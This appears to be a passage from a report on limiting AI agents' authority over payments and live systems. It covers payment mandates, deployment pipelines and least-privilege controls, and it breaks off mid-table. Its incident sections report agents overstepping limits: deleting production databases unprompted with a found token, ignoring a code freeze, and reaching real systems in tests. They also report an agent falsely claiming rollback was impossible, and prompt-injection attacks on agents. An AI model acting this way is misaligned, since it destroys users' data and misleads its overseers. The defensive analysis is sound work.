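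For now, the principal can make these checks itself, in the code that examines purchases before the agent's key signs them. That code can compare the $480 cap with the exit costs in the purchase record and refuse any contract with an automatic renewal. It would still miss an exit fee that the agent failed to find in the terms, so a person should read larger contracts.

The principal should also test that each limit works as intended, because the AP2 documentation is inconsistent about units. It defines the amount range in cents, but one example gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. It gives no unit for the budget field. Someone could enter a budget of 48,000 intending $480, and the software could enforce it as $48,000. Attempting a purchase just above the intended limit in a test system would expose the error.

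### When a valid signature covers too much

A signature protects a mandate from later changes, but it can't show that the mandate was sensible when the user approved it. Aviv and colleagues studied this weakness by dividing an AP2 purchase into five phases, from setting up keys to storing receipts. They catalogued 48 threats across five system designs and built demonstrations that covered all eight of the threats that scored as high-risk in at least one design.

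One high-risk threat is that an attacker misleads the agent before anyone signs. Product listings, tool results and messages from other agents all influence the purchase, but AP2's signatures don't protect them. A manipulated listing might lead an agent to choose an overpriced mug or draft a mandate broader than the user's request, and every signature could still be valid. Earlier research on AP2 version 0.1, which Aviv and colleagues cite, found that malicious content could change an agent's product rankings and leak users' data despite signed mandates.

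The scoring method averages a conventional security score with one for features of AI agents, such as autonomy and unpredictability, then multiplies the result by 0.97 because the attacks were demonstrations. Misleading the agent before signing scored 8.3 and 6.5, for a final score of 7.2 out of 10. Reusing an old mandate scored 8.9 and 4.0, for a final score of 6.3, which counts as medium. Reuse ended up in the lower category despite its higher conventional score because it depended less on AI, which isn't a reason for a principal worried about losing money to ignore it. The scores also assume no added defences, so they don't estimate how often either attack would succeed.

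The design of the marketplace matters too. If a user allows payments to a well-known marketplace, her list of allowed payees won't stop the agent from buying from a seller there she has never heard of. When the agent and the merchant use the same tool server, an attacker who controls that server can mislead both sides of the purchase.

Some of this danger comes from limits that nobody sets. If the manager in the Lisbon case approves a mandate of up to $600 for "a flight to Lisbon" without listing any payees, the agent may buy from any seller that accepts it. The approval screen should show the $600 maximum, the words "any seller" if no payees are listed, how many purchases the mandate allows, and when it expires. If the screen showed only a summary such as "Book my Lisbon flight", the manager's signature would still be valid, but the manager would not have seen these terms.

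AP2 requires that the trusted surface contain no language model, but this doesn't guarantee that the surface will display spending limits faithfully. Aviv and colleagues treat faithful display as a separate security requirement, since ordinary code can also omit or misstate a limit. Even a clear screen helps only if people read it, which depends on how often the agent asks for their attention.

### When small payments exceed the budget

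If an office lets its agent buy supplies for up to $50 at a time, twenty valid purchases in a week come to $1,000.

AP2's budget setting addresses this by adding each new payment to the total spent under the same mandate and rejecting the payment if the sum is over the limit. A $200 budget would stop the office's agent after four $50 purchases. This requires somebody to keep the running total, and support for doing so varies. FARIGATE's mandate-checking software records budget and recurrence limits but doesn't yet enforce them across payments, according to its documentation.

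The budget also covers only one mandate. If five employees each approve a $200 mandate for the same agent, it may spend $1,000 in total. The payments company Dakota describes a similar problem in its system, where each payee has a separate budget unless the customer sets an overall ceiling. Without that ceiling, an agent with a budget of $200 per payee and three approved payees could spend $600. Dakota therefore doesn't let a customer add a payee to an existing mandate unless the mandate has a ceiling on the total amount or number of payments.

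An agent can also exceed its budget by sending payments at the same time. If it has spent $170 of its $200 and sends two $20 payments at once, the software may approve both because each one alone would bring the total to $190. The agent would then have spent $210. To prevent this, the software has to check the total and reserve the money in a single step, so that it counts the first payment before checking the second.

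The office could keep one ledger for all its mandates and payment methods, and have its own code check that ledger before any agent signs. It could also fund the agent from a separate account that holds only $200. This limit is cruder, but the agent can't get around it by opening a new mandate. The agent could still sign a contract that costs more than the balance.

### Payments that any holder of the signature can submit

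In a typical x402 payment, the agent's wallet signs an authorisation, and a company called a facilitator submits it to the blockchain. A study by You et al. examined whether the signature enforces the terms of the purchase. They compared 12 ways of authorising a payment against nine kinds of violation, such as paying the wrong recipient, paying late or using one payment for another order. They predicted which violations each method would prevent, then ran 31,800 trials on local copies of real contract code, and every result matched the predictions.

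They also sampled 26,653 signed authorisations that facilitators and others had submitted for payment between May and November 2026. The payments were in USDC, a stablecoin tied to the dollar, on Coinbase's Base network. Each signature fixed the payer, the recipient and the amount, but in 98.7% of cases anyone who held it could have submitted the payment.

Someone who obtained such a signature couldn't redirect the money, but they could disrupt the purchase by submitting the payment at the wrong time. They could also make the payment count towards another order at the same price if the merchant checked only the amount and recipient. Of the authorisations that You and colleagues could decode, half had at least 296 seconds left when they were redeemed, and 0.6% had more than 30 days. In a subset of short samples, 40.1% of payments overlapped with another that had the same payer, recipient and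 amount. A merchant could tell these apart only by tracking each signature's one-time number.

The 98.7% therefore measures exposure to misuse, and You and colleagues observed no actual misuse. The agents were paying for web services, with a median payment of $0.0055 and 99% of payments below a dollar, so the finding is a poor guide to the risk of a $400 purchase.

The fix has two parts. First, the wallet can calculate the one-time number from the terms of the order, so the merchant can confirm which order a payment belongs to. In the tests, this stopped one payment from counting for another order and added nothing to the network fee. The second part, restricting who may submit the payment, takes more work. Mandatelock, a small contract built by You and colleagues, receives the payment, checks that the right facilitator submitted it within the agreed time, and forwards the money to the merchant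 in the same transaction.

Mandatelock rejected all 10,800 test payments in which someone had altered the mandate. Of the 1,200 payments with unaltered mandates, it accepted the 233 that came from an allowed sender at an allowed time. It used 25% more computation than a transfer that only the recipient could submit, which added about $0.00018 per payment. For the median payment, that would raise the settlement cost from 13% to 16% of the amount.

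Mandatelock protects the payment better, but it can leave the person approving it with less information about what they are paying for. When You and colleagues tried it with the MetaMask wallet, the approval screen showed Mandatelock's address as the recipient and didn't name the merchant or the order. They recommend that wallets check the mandate and display its terms. Mandatelock also handles only single payments of an exact amount, so it couldn't enforce the transcription contract's yearly total, and it offers no refunds.

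### Holding the money until delivery

Escrow delays the moment when a stablecoin payment becomes irreversible. The buyer's money goes to a neutral holder, which pays the seller after delivery or returns the money if the order fails. Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol offers this through a contract. You et al. recommend it over Mandatelock for payments that need a delayed release or a refund. They found it in only 0.5% of their sample.

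TessPay, a proposed "verify-then-pay" system for agents, holds money in escrow while an agent carries out a task and releases it only after software has checked evidence that the task is complete. This suits work with a clear test, such as converting 1,000 files to another format. A market report is harder to judge, because software can confirm that the report arrived but not that its advice is sound. Someone has to decide in advance what counts as completion, and if they choose a poor test, the system may pay for useless work.

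In the mug case, escrow would help if the user saw a dispatch notice for 100 mugs before the shop was paid, because she could object while the payment was still reversible. But the shop might already have posted the order, so it would want a rule on who pays for the return. If the escrow released the money automatically on delivery, the user would have to notice the error before the parcel arrived.

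Escrow also adds expense and delay. In tests by You and colleagues, a payment through Coinbase's contracts cost $0.00138, compared with $0.00072 for an ordinary x402 payment. That is about a quarter of the median payment in their sample, though it would hardly matter on a $40 subscription. The test covered an immediate payment, so a separate release after delivery would cost more. While the money is in escrow, the buyer can't spend it elsewhere and the seller has to wait for it. A small supplier may not have enough cash to wait.

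Some sellers won't wait until delivery to be paid. An airline, for example, may demand full payment before issuing a ticket. With the transcription service, the principal could put the first $40 in escrow for the 14-day refund period, but the contract already guarantees a refund during that time. Once the period ends, the principal would owe the remaining payments or the $220 exit fee, with or without escrow.

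## What an agent can change through staging environments and deployment pipelines

Software can enforce a spending limit by comparing the amount of each payment with a cap, but a change to a live system has no such amount to check. The online shop's agent had permission only to propose code changes, yet a proposal of a few lines led to the deletion of the delivery notes from the live database. To find out what else the agent could affect, the shop has to trace a change through its deployment pipeline and check whose credentials each step uses.

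### From a branch to the live database

Pipelines differ between companies, but most contain some version of the eight steps in the table. They start in a repository, which stores the code and all its earlier versions.

| Step | What happens at the shop | Credential that does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Branch | The agent edits a separate copy of the code, which affects nobody else | The agent's own, which can write only to its branches |
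| Automated tests | A test machine runs the edited copy and looks for errors | The machine's password for a test database |
| Review | A colleague would read the change, but the shop skips this for small changes that pass the tests | The colleague's login, unused here |
| Merge | The repository adds the change to the main code | The repository's own authority |
| Build | The pipeline turns the main code into a package that servers can run | A key to the store of finished packages |
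| Staging | The pipeline installs the package on staging and removes the column there | The staging password |
| Promotion | A rule sends the package onward after ten minutes without errors | The pipeline's permission to start a release |
| Production | The pipeline installs the package and removes the column from the live database | The production password |

The agent uses its own credential only for the step in the top row. After that, the repository and the pipeline use credentials that the agent never sees and that work the same way whoever wrote the change. The agent's permissions page would list only write access to its own branches, which is accurate but covers just one of the eight steps.

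Hiding a production password from an agent doesn't necessarily prevent its code from running in production. Railway, a hosting company, lets customers restrict an environment so that ordinary team members can't see its variables, where developers usually keep passwords. Abdelwahab notes that those members can still start a deployment there by pushing new code to the repository. An agent with the same access could do this too.

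Testing an agent's code means running it before anyone has reviewed or merged it, and the code can do whatever the test machine can do. Many pipelines also read their instructions from a file in the repository, so an agent that is allowed to edit every file on its branch may be able to rewrite the tests meant to stop a bad change.

The shop's agent at least starts with one narrow credential, while agents that run on a developer's computer often start with many more. According to @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, a Japanese article on agent failures, they inherit the developer's cloud credentials, pipeline tokens and connections to production databases. With that access, an agent may be able to change production without going through the pipeline.

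### Drawing reach as a graph

A drawing makes an agent's reach easier to see. Every system and every credential gets a dot, called a node. An arrow, called an edge, runs from A to B if A can change B, as a password lets its holder alter a database, or if A can trigger B, as a merge starts a build. A credential also needs an arrow from everything that can read it or use it. The agent's reach is then every node that somebody can arrive at by starting from the agent and following the arrows:

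$$\text{reach}(a) = \{\,v : \text{some path of arrows leads from } a \text{ to } v\,\}$$

To work it out by hand, the shop starts a list with only the agent on it. It adds every node that an arrow leads to from something already on the list, and repeats this until a round adds nothing new. For the shop's agent, the result is one long chain:

> agent → branch → tests → main code → build → staging → production release → production password → live database

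Only one of the chain's eight arrows represents a permission the shop intentionally gave the agent. Further arrows lead from the live database to the month-end report that failed and to the drivers who relied on the notes.

Removing any one of the eight arrows would put the live database out of the agent's reach. The shop should remove the arrow from the tests to the main code, and only for the agent's branches, because that disrupts the least work. The agent could still write code and see its test results, but its changes would wait until a person merged them. Everyone else's work would carry on as before. Removing the arrow from the production password to the database would stop everyone from releasing database changes, and removing automatic promotion would hold every colleague's work in staging until someone sent it on.

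A single cut is enough only if every path runs through it. Suppose a developer once gave the test machine the production password, so that a test could read real orders. The graph would then contain a much shorter path:

> agent → branch → tests → production password → live database

Stopping automatic merges does not close this path. The shop could close both paths by cutting the arrow from the branch to the tests, but then nobody would find out whether the agent's code works. It would do better to stop the automatic merges and take the password off the test machine, then work out the reach again in case there is a third path.

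The graph overstates the danger in one respect, because its arrows show what can happen but not how likely it is. Tests do stop many bad changes, but they catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and nobody at the shop had written a test for the month-end report. A more serious weakness is that the graph includes only the arrows that somebody knew about when drawing it.

### How staging fails as a boundary

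Promotion is supposed to be the only automatic path from staging to production, but small conveniences tend to create others.

Shared credentials are the most direct way for an agent working in staging to change production. If both environments accept the same password or administrator's token, an address in a settings file may be all that determines whether a command deletes test data or production data. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for the test database, and backups saved only part of the data. Such a mistake does damage only if the agent's credential also works on the production database.

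Two systems can also have separate passwords and still share storage. The shop might run separate programs for staging and production but keep the uploaded pictures for both in one folder. An agent that clears out old test pictures would then remove product photos from the live website without logging in to production.

A test system may also use real outside services. Suppose the shop's staging copy holds the live key for its email service, and the agent tests a new "your parcel is delayed" message on every customer in the test database. This does little harm if the customers are invented, but if a developer filled the database by copying 3,000 real customers, they all receive the message and the shop can't take it back. A live payment key would be worse, since each test order could charge somebody's card. Payment companies commonly issue separate test keys to prevent this, but someone has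 to remember to use them.

Customer data copied into staging creates a problem even when no message goes out. An agent can delete the copy without harm because the original is intact, but disclosing the copy does as much harm as disclosing the original, and companies often guard staging less carefully than production. A rule that lets an agent do anything in staging would therefore be reckless because it covers disclosures, though it would be reasonable to allow deletions.

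Finally, staging often has an open connection to the internet, so an agent there can reach any public website or service. Testing environments at AI companies have had the same fault. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models taking security tests reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

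Even a completely isolated staging system can let a bad change through. At the shop, ten minutes without errors showed only that the parts that ran during that time still worked, and those parts did not include the month-end report.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Railway API*), an agent working in staging destroyed the company's production database. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder described the incident in a post about a day later (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

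The agent was doing a routine task when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a database's files, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token to do this, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services, and writes that he didn't know it could also delete storage.

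The agent then sent Railway one request containing the token, the command to delete a volume and the volume's identifier, a string of letters and digits. The request, which Abdelwahab reproduces in his account for Railway, doesn't mention an environment. Railway's software deleted the volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation, along with the backups that Railway kept on it.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. In the meantime PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company Stripe was still billing PocketOS's newest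 customers for accounts that no longer existed in the database.

Crane posted on Monday 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab also writes that the customer is running again with all its data. Techzine, however, writes that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from the past few months, and the OECD's incident entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss". Both match Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery. The later version is much more likely to be right, because Crane and Railway agree that the data came back even though they were arguing in public over who was to blame. The entry's "30-hour outage" probably comes from the same first post, where 30 hours is how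 long Crane had been waiting for an answer. His customers were already working from the old backup by then.

The accounts of the backups are also more compatible than they seem. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway separately keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. Crane therefore had no recent copy he could use and didn't know that Railway had one. During the weekend, PocketOS had good reason to think the deletion was R4 on Waghmare and Sufi's scale. It turned out to be R3, because recovery was possible but depended on an outside company.

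Each side is partly right about the token. Crane complains that every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project, or environment within a project, but that this token covered the entire account. He concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path led to the broadest token. A token limited to staging should have failed on a production volume. But those limits restrict where a token works, not what it can do there, so Crane seems to be right that he couldn't have made an ordinary token that could only change web addresses.

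Drawn as a graph, the path looks like this:

> agent → unrelated file → token → Railway's programming interface → production volume → backups on the volume

The agent's path to the deletion did not pass through staging or the deployment pipeline. PocketOS could have required reviews, tests and a person's approval for every release, and none of them would have applied. As Abdelwahab points out, Railway's interface handled the agent's request as it would have handled a deployment script's, because it checked only for a valid token. Limiting the token or having Railway delay the deletion would have interrupted this path.

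PocketOS was also lucky that its agent deleted the volume that held its database. Another Railway customer later lost a production database to an SQL command, an instruction that the database itself carries out (docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The customer had no backups, had read about the PocketOS rescue and asked for the same. The reply on Railway's forum was that deleting a volume is an event in Railway's infrastructure, and the company keeps a safeguard for it. An SQL command is a valid user action inside a volume that is still intact, so Railway had nothing to roll back. If the PocketOS agent had emptied the tables instead, Crane might have been stuck with his three-month-old copy.

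### What the agent wrote afterwards

Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and its answer became the most famous part of the story. The agent listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession and presents it as the agent "on the record, in writing".

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. A language model produces text by continuing the text it has been given, which here included a list of rules, a record of the deletion and a question from someone whose company had just lost its data. An apology that goes through the rules one by one is a likely continuation, whatever led the agent to delete the data. The explanation may be correct, but an investigator would need other evidence to confirm it.

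The request, the token and the file that held it are all on record. The agent claims it did not open Railway's documentation first, and an investigator could check this in the log of its tool calls. The agent's text refers to a staging volume that might be shared between environments, while Abdelwahab calls it a production volume. Neither account settles how the agent came to use that volume's identifier.

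Crane's main conclusion is that the systems an agent connects to must enforce the agent's limits. This follows even without the confession, because the agent had instructions against destructive actions and the request still went through.

The Replit case of July 2025 is a good reason for caution about agents' statements about their own motives. After deleting Jason Lemkin's database, Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and when asked to rate the damage, it answered 95 out of 100 (Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze and deletes entire company*). The same agent had wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. If an agent's report can be wrong about something a person can test in minutes, there is little reason to trust what it says about its motives.

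### Replit, Amazon and a television season

On the ninth day of building an application with Replit's agent, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted live records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. He had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent to do nothing more without permission. Fortune (2025) describes the freeze as a protective measure, but it can't have removed the agent's access, because the deletion worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded that the company had begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically. PocketOS had a staging environment that its agent found a way around, but Lemkin's project apparently had no such boundary.

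In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had suffered at least two outages after engineers let its own AI coding tools make changes without oversight. In the main incident, a tool called Kiro reportedly chose to delete and rebuild a system that customers use, which was then down for 13 hours (The Decoder, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*). The tools reportedly had an operator's permissions, and nobody had to review their changes.

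In a published reply, Amazon confirmed an interruption in December 2025 but attributed it to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not to AI. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company called the report of a second event entirely false. It also said it had since made peer review mandatory for production access.

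Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in calling the cause "user error". But it doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the system. It says that a role had the wrong access, and that any tool or person using that role could have caused the same trouble. In both versions, the role had access to production that it shouldn't have had. The length of the outage remains unresolved, since Amazon calls it brief and gives no figure.

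The agent's role is least certain in the October 2026 case, in which the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge*. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the season. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4's answers changed over the day. The broadcaster first said it knew nothing about AI being involved. Its programme director then said that no "independently acting AI agent" was responsible and that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. By mid-afternoon, TV4 had investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI.

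Neither TV4 nor Mastiff has published technical details, so outsiders can't tell which version is right. A person giving an agent too much access would also count as a human factor. Until one of the companies explains more, the agent's role is reported but unconfirmed. The consequences are better established. The raw footage survived, but several hundred people may have to work on the new edit, and TV4 has moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

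### Why the cases don't give a rate

The security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* presents 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many tasks agents carried out over the same period. The rate would be about one in 530 if they carried out 100,000 tasks, and about one in five million if they carried out a billion. Cyera also sells products that monitor agents, so it has a reason to look hard for failures but not to count successes.

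Anthropic's review of its security tests is a rare case in which the total number of runs is known. Its staff searched 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents in six of them, or about one run in 23,500, according to Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*. But the models had been instructed to break into systems they were told were simulated, so we can infer little from this rate about an agent that edits code for a shop. The count was also too low, because Anthropic later found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that its automated search had missed.

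Incident lists also contain factual errors. A researcher who counted permanent data losses from the OECD's entry would include PocketOS, which got its data back. In November 2026 the law professor William Baude asked Claude to update page numbers in some old lecture notes, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of notes, which he recovered through Dropbox. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* covers his case. It also repeats the report that an agent deleted the Swedish television edit but omits TV4's finding that a person was responsible, which can make a disputed case look settled.

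Other errors make the count too low. Cases become public mostly when the loss is large, the victim is angry or the agent has written something quotable. A company that restores a deleted table before anyone notices has no reason to announce it. Amazon published its account of the December interruption only after a newspaper had written about it.

The lists also don't compare agents with people doing the same work, which is the comparison a principal most needs. Developers deleted production databases by mistake long before they had agents, and the Railway customer who lost everything to an SQL command doesn't mention using an agent. An agent might delete live data less often per task than an engineer and still do more damage in total, because it carries out many more tasks. Nobody has yet published the figures needed to compare the two.

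## Restricting an agent's access to live systems

A company can decide what its own agent should be able to delete without knowing how often agents cause accidents. The usual starting point is least privilege, the principle that a person or program should have only the permissions its job requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains why this principle is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. A developer can list the files and services that a conventional program needs, but an agent may be given almost any job by a user who may know nothing about security. Agents therefore typically have access to all their tools for every task.

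### Why an instruction is not a limit

Suppose a shop instructs its agent to "never delete production data". The model reads this instruction along with the task, files and error messages, then writes its next tool call. If that call is a deletion, the surrounding code still sends it to the database, which checks only the credential. If the credential is read-only, the database rejects the deletion with an error, whether the agent misread the task, guessed wrongly or followed a prompt injection.

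Tests suggest that instructions alone are weak protection. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, but they still permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models that managed their own use of permissions. Attacks using injected instructions succeeded 90.55% of the time against agents that decided one step at a time and 79.05% of the time against agents that planned first. Both tests used deliberately difficult cases, so neither measures how often agents fail in ordinary work.

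Training a model to use less authority helps a little. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model this way and reduced its use of excess authority by 6.99 percentage points. They conclude that such training does not replace enforced limits.

The limit has to be in the system that receives the call, or at a point that every call must pass through. Not every call had to pass through PocketOS's deployment pipeline. Instructions are still worth writing, since an agent whose instructions state its limits makes fewer calls that will fail.

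### The agent's own account and credentials

An agent that runs under a developer's login can do whatever she can do. Giving the agent its own account removes its access to everything else her login reaches, and the logs then show whether she or the agent acted. In *Back to the Future*, a post for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Fisher (2026) warns against sharing users' credentials with agents. One reason, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, is that sharing makes it hard to establish who carried out a financial transaction.

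A separate account for the agent takes some work to set up, then adds almost no delay. But it gives little protection if someone copies all the developer's permissions into it, or if the agent still runs on her laptop, where it can read her saved passwords. The agent needs its own machine or a container, an isolated environment that holds only the files somebody puts there.

Separate credentials for staging and production prevent an agent working in the staging or test systems from reaching the live database. They slow the agent down mainly when a fault appears only with live data, which the agent can't see. A read-only production credential that hides customers' names and addresses is often enough to investigate such faults. Companies sometimes defeat the separation by letting both passwords work on both databases, or by leaving the production password in a settings file on the test machine.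 Someone should try a harmless read of the production database with the staging credential and confirm that it fails.

### Tokens limited by action, resource and time

The token that PocketOS's agent found was meant for managing web addresses. Ideally, it would have allowed only changes to one site's addresses, and only for an hour. Limits like these keep a credential from reaching anything the task doesn't need, so a lost or misused token does less damage. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also recommends limiting the arguments of each call (such as the recipient or the amount), the data it returns, and the authority an agent can pass to a helper agent.

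The agent has to stop when its token expires or when the task needs more access than the token grants. Software can renew the token in moments, but a person can take hours.

Many misconfigurations start with the defaults. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited frameworks for building agents and found that they controlled which tools an agent had but, by default, didn't check whether each call was authorised. An agent with a refund tool could refund any order, not just the one a customer had asked about. Add-ons cause similar problems. *SkillScope* (2026) found that 6,590 of 68,312 "skills", packages that extend what an agent can do, had more privileges than their tasks needed.

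An agent can also use one permission to gain broader access. Zhu and Wang point out that Amazon's cloud separates permission to launch a server from permission to give that server a role. An agent that may launch servers and give them any role can create one with administrator rights, even if the agent's own token lacks those rights.

### Proposing a change and applying it

A repository accepts changes to a protected branch only under set conditions, such as approval by a named reviewer. If the main code is protected this way, a change that passes the agent's tests no longer goes straight into it, as the delivery-notes change did. Each change has to wait for a person to approve it, which may take minutes or days.

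On GitHub, a widely used code host, administrators are exempt from these rules by default, so an agent working through an administrator's account can ignore them. An approval may also remain valid after later edits unless someone turns on the setting that cancels it. The pipeline should take its instructions from the main branch so the agent can't rewrite the tests the reviewer relies on.

Branch protection covers only code, but an agent may also change prices, web addresses or user accounts through other tools. The agent can instead write down the exact change it wants, and a separate process can apply it after approval, using a credential the agent cannot access. The agent then has no direct way to change the live system. Even a one-word correction has to wait for approval, so a shop may want to exempt changes it can easily reverse.

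Separating the agent that proposes changes from the process that applies them fails if the agent can start that process itself. It also fails if a person approves a task rather than a specific change. A person who approves "update the prices" might be approving a price of $1 for everything in the shop.

### Deletion protection and two-person release

Deletion protection makes a hosting service reject any request to delete a database or storage volume until someone turns the protection off. While it is on, an agent with the production credential can't delete the whole database. The only drawback is an extra step when somebody wants to delete something. Delayed deletion, like Railway's, means paying for the storage a little longer.

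The protection does little if the credential that can delete the database can also turn the protection off. It usually doesn't block SQL commands like the one that wiped another Railway customer's database either, so the principal also has to remove the agent's permission to delete tables and rows.

Some destructive acts will still be necessary, such as removing a table that nobody uses. Two-person release makes the credential for such an act available only after two people have approved it from their own accounts, so no single person or agent can carry it out alone. This is the slowest of the controls, because an approver may be asleep or on holiday, so it suits acts that are rare and hard to reverse. It becomes a formality if one person holds both accounts, if the agent counts as one of the two approvers, or if an emergency exemption stays open after the emergency.

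### A small shop before and after

Suppose an owner and a part-time developer run the mug shop, and an agent maintains its website. The table shows the agent's permissions before and after they apply these controls.

| Permission | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The owner's, on her laptop | The agent's own, in a container |
| Website code | Writes directly to the main code | Writes to its own branches, and the developer merges |
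| Staging | Shares a password with production | Has its own password and invented customers |
| Reading live data | Everything | Products, stock and orders, without names or addresses |
| Changing live data | Everything | Stock counts and product descriptions, after saving the old values |
| Changing the database's structure | Directly | By proposal, which the pipeline applies after the developer approves |
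| Deleting tables or backups | Yes | No, only the owner and developer together |
| Hosting account | Permanent token for the whole account | One-hour token that can only restart staging |
| Email to customers | Sends | Drafts for the owner to send |

A website's owner asks an agent to make the site faster. The agent finds a large table of old orders that no page reads and sends the database a command to delete the table.

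Under the old permissions, the agent sends the command using the owner's password, which allows deletions, so the database deletes the table at once. In January the shop's accountant needs those orders for the tax return. Recovering them depends on the backups, which the agent could also have deleted.

Under the new permissions, the agent sends the same command with its own credential, and the database returns an error. The agent then proposes the deletion as a change to the database's structure. The change passes every test on staging, because no test covers the tax return. Suppose the developer is in a hurry, misses the deletion among 40 other lines and approves the change. The pipeline's usual credential can add tables but not remove them, so the release fails. The developer has to ask the owner for a joint release, and the owner recognises the table as the one her accountant uses.

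With these controls, removing the table might take two days instead of a minute, even if it really was useless. They also depend on the owner knowing what the table is for. A cautious shop would rename the table first and delete it only after a year, by which time anyone who needed it would probably have complained.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance supports most of these controls, but nearly all of it is advice. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), a post NIST published in October 2026, sets out ten tenets, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these tenets, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Organisations should also keep what an agent may do separate from what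 it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet.

Earlier that month, NIST and two other US agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents with agents. The practices include least-privilege access and a list of permitted network destinations, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies also advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but can also apply to companies that use them.

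NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must apply, may lead to a document closer to a requirement. According to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI systems, which federal agencies must now call "super intelligence". In January 2026 it circulated an outline of one adaptation for discussion.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, uses firmer language. Its verification standard for AI requires application code or a policy engine, not the model, to decide which actions an agent may take, as Jing notes. The standard binds only companies that choose to meet it or promise a customer that they will. The Model Context Protocol's specification recommends that an agent start with minimal permissions and request more when necessary, but it requires servers to account for broad permissions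 that include narrower ones, as *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) explains.

In January 2026, Singapore's government launched a framework for companies that use agents, written by its Infocomm Media Development Authority (MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)). The framework recommends least-privilege access to tools and data, isolated development environments, and human approval at important points, particularly before irreversible actions (Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI*). Compliance is voluntary, but according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

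### Permissions for a single task

The mug shop's new permissions stay the same whatever the owner asks for, so an agent that is only checking stock can still rewrite product descriptions. Several research systems narrow an agent's permissions further for each task.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to read the user's request and write rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Ordinary code then checks every call against the rules. As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules, and a logic solver checks whether they would allow any call that the old rules blocked. Narrower rules take effect automatically, but wider ones need approval. If malicious instructions on a web page lead the model to propose a rule that lets the agent email a stranger, the solver flags the rule as an expansion, so it needs approval.

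On the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the software automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the rule updates were expansions.

*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a separate token for each call. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money is valid for one payment within 30 seconds. The recipient's name must also come from a trusted source, such as the user's request. If it appears only in a document the agent has read, the software refuses the payment. The table shows the results on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark.

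| Model and benchmark | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Fall in tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
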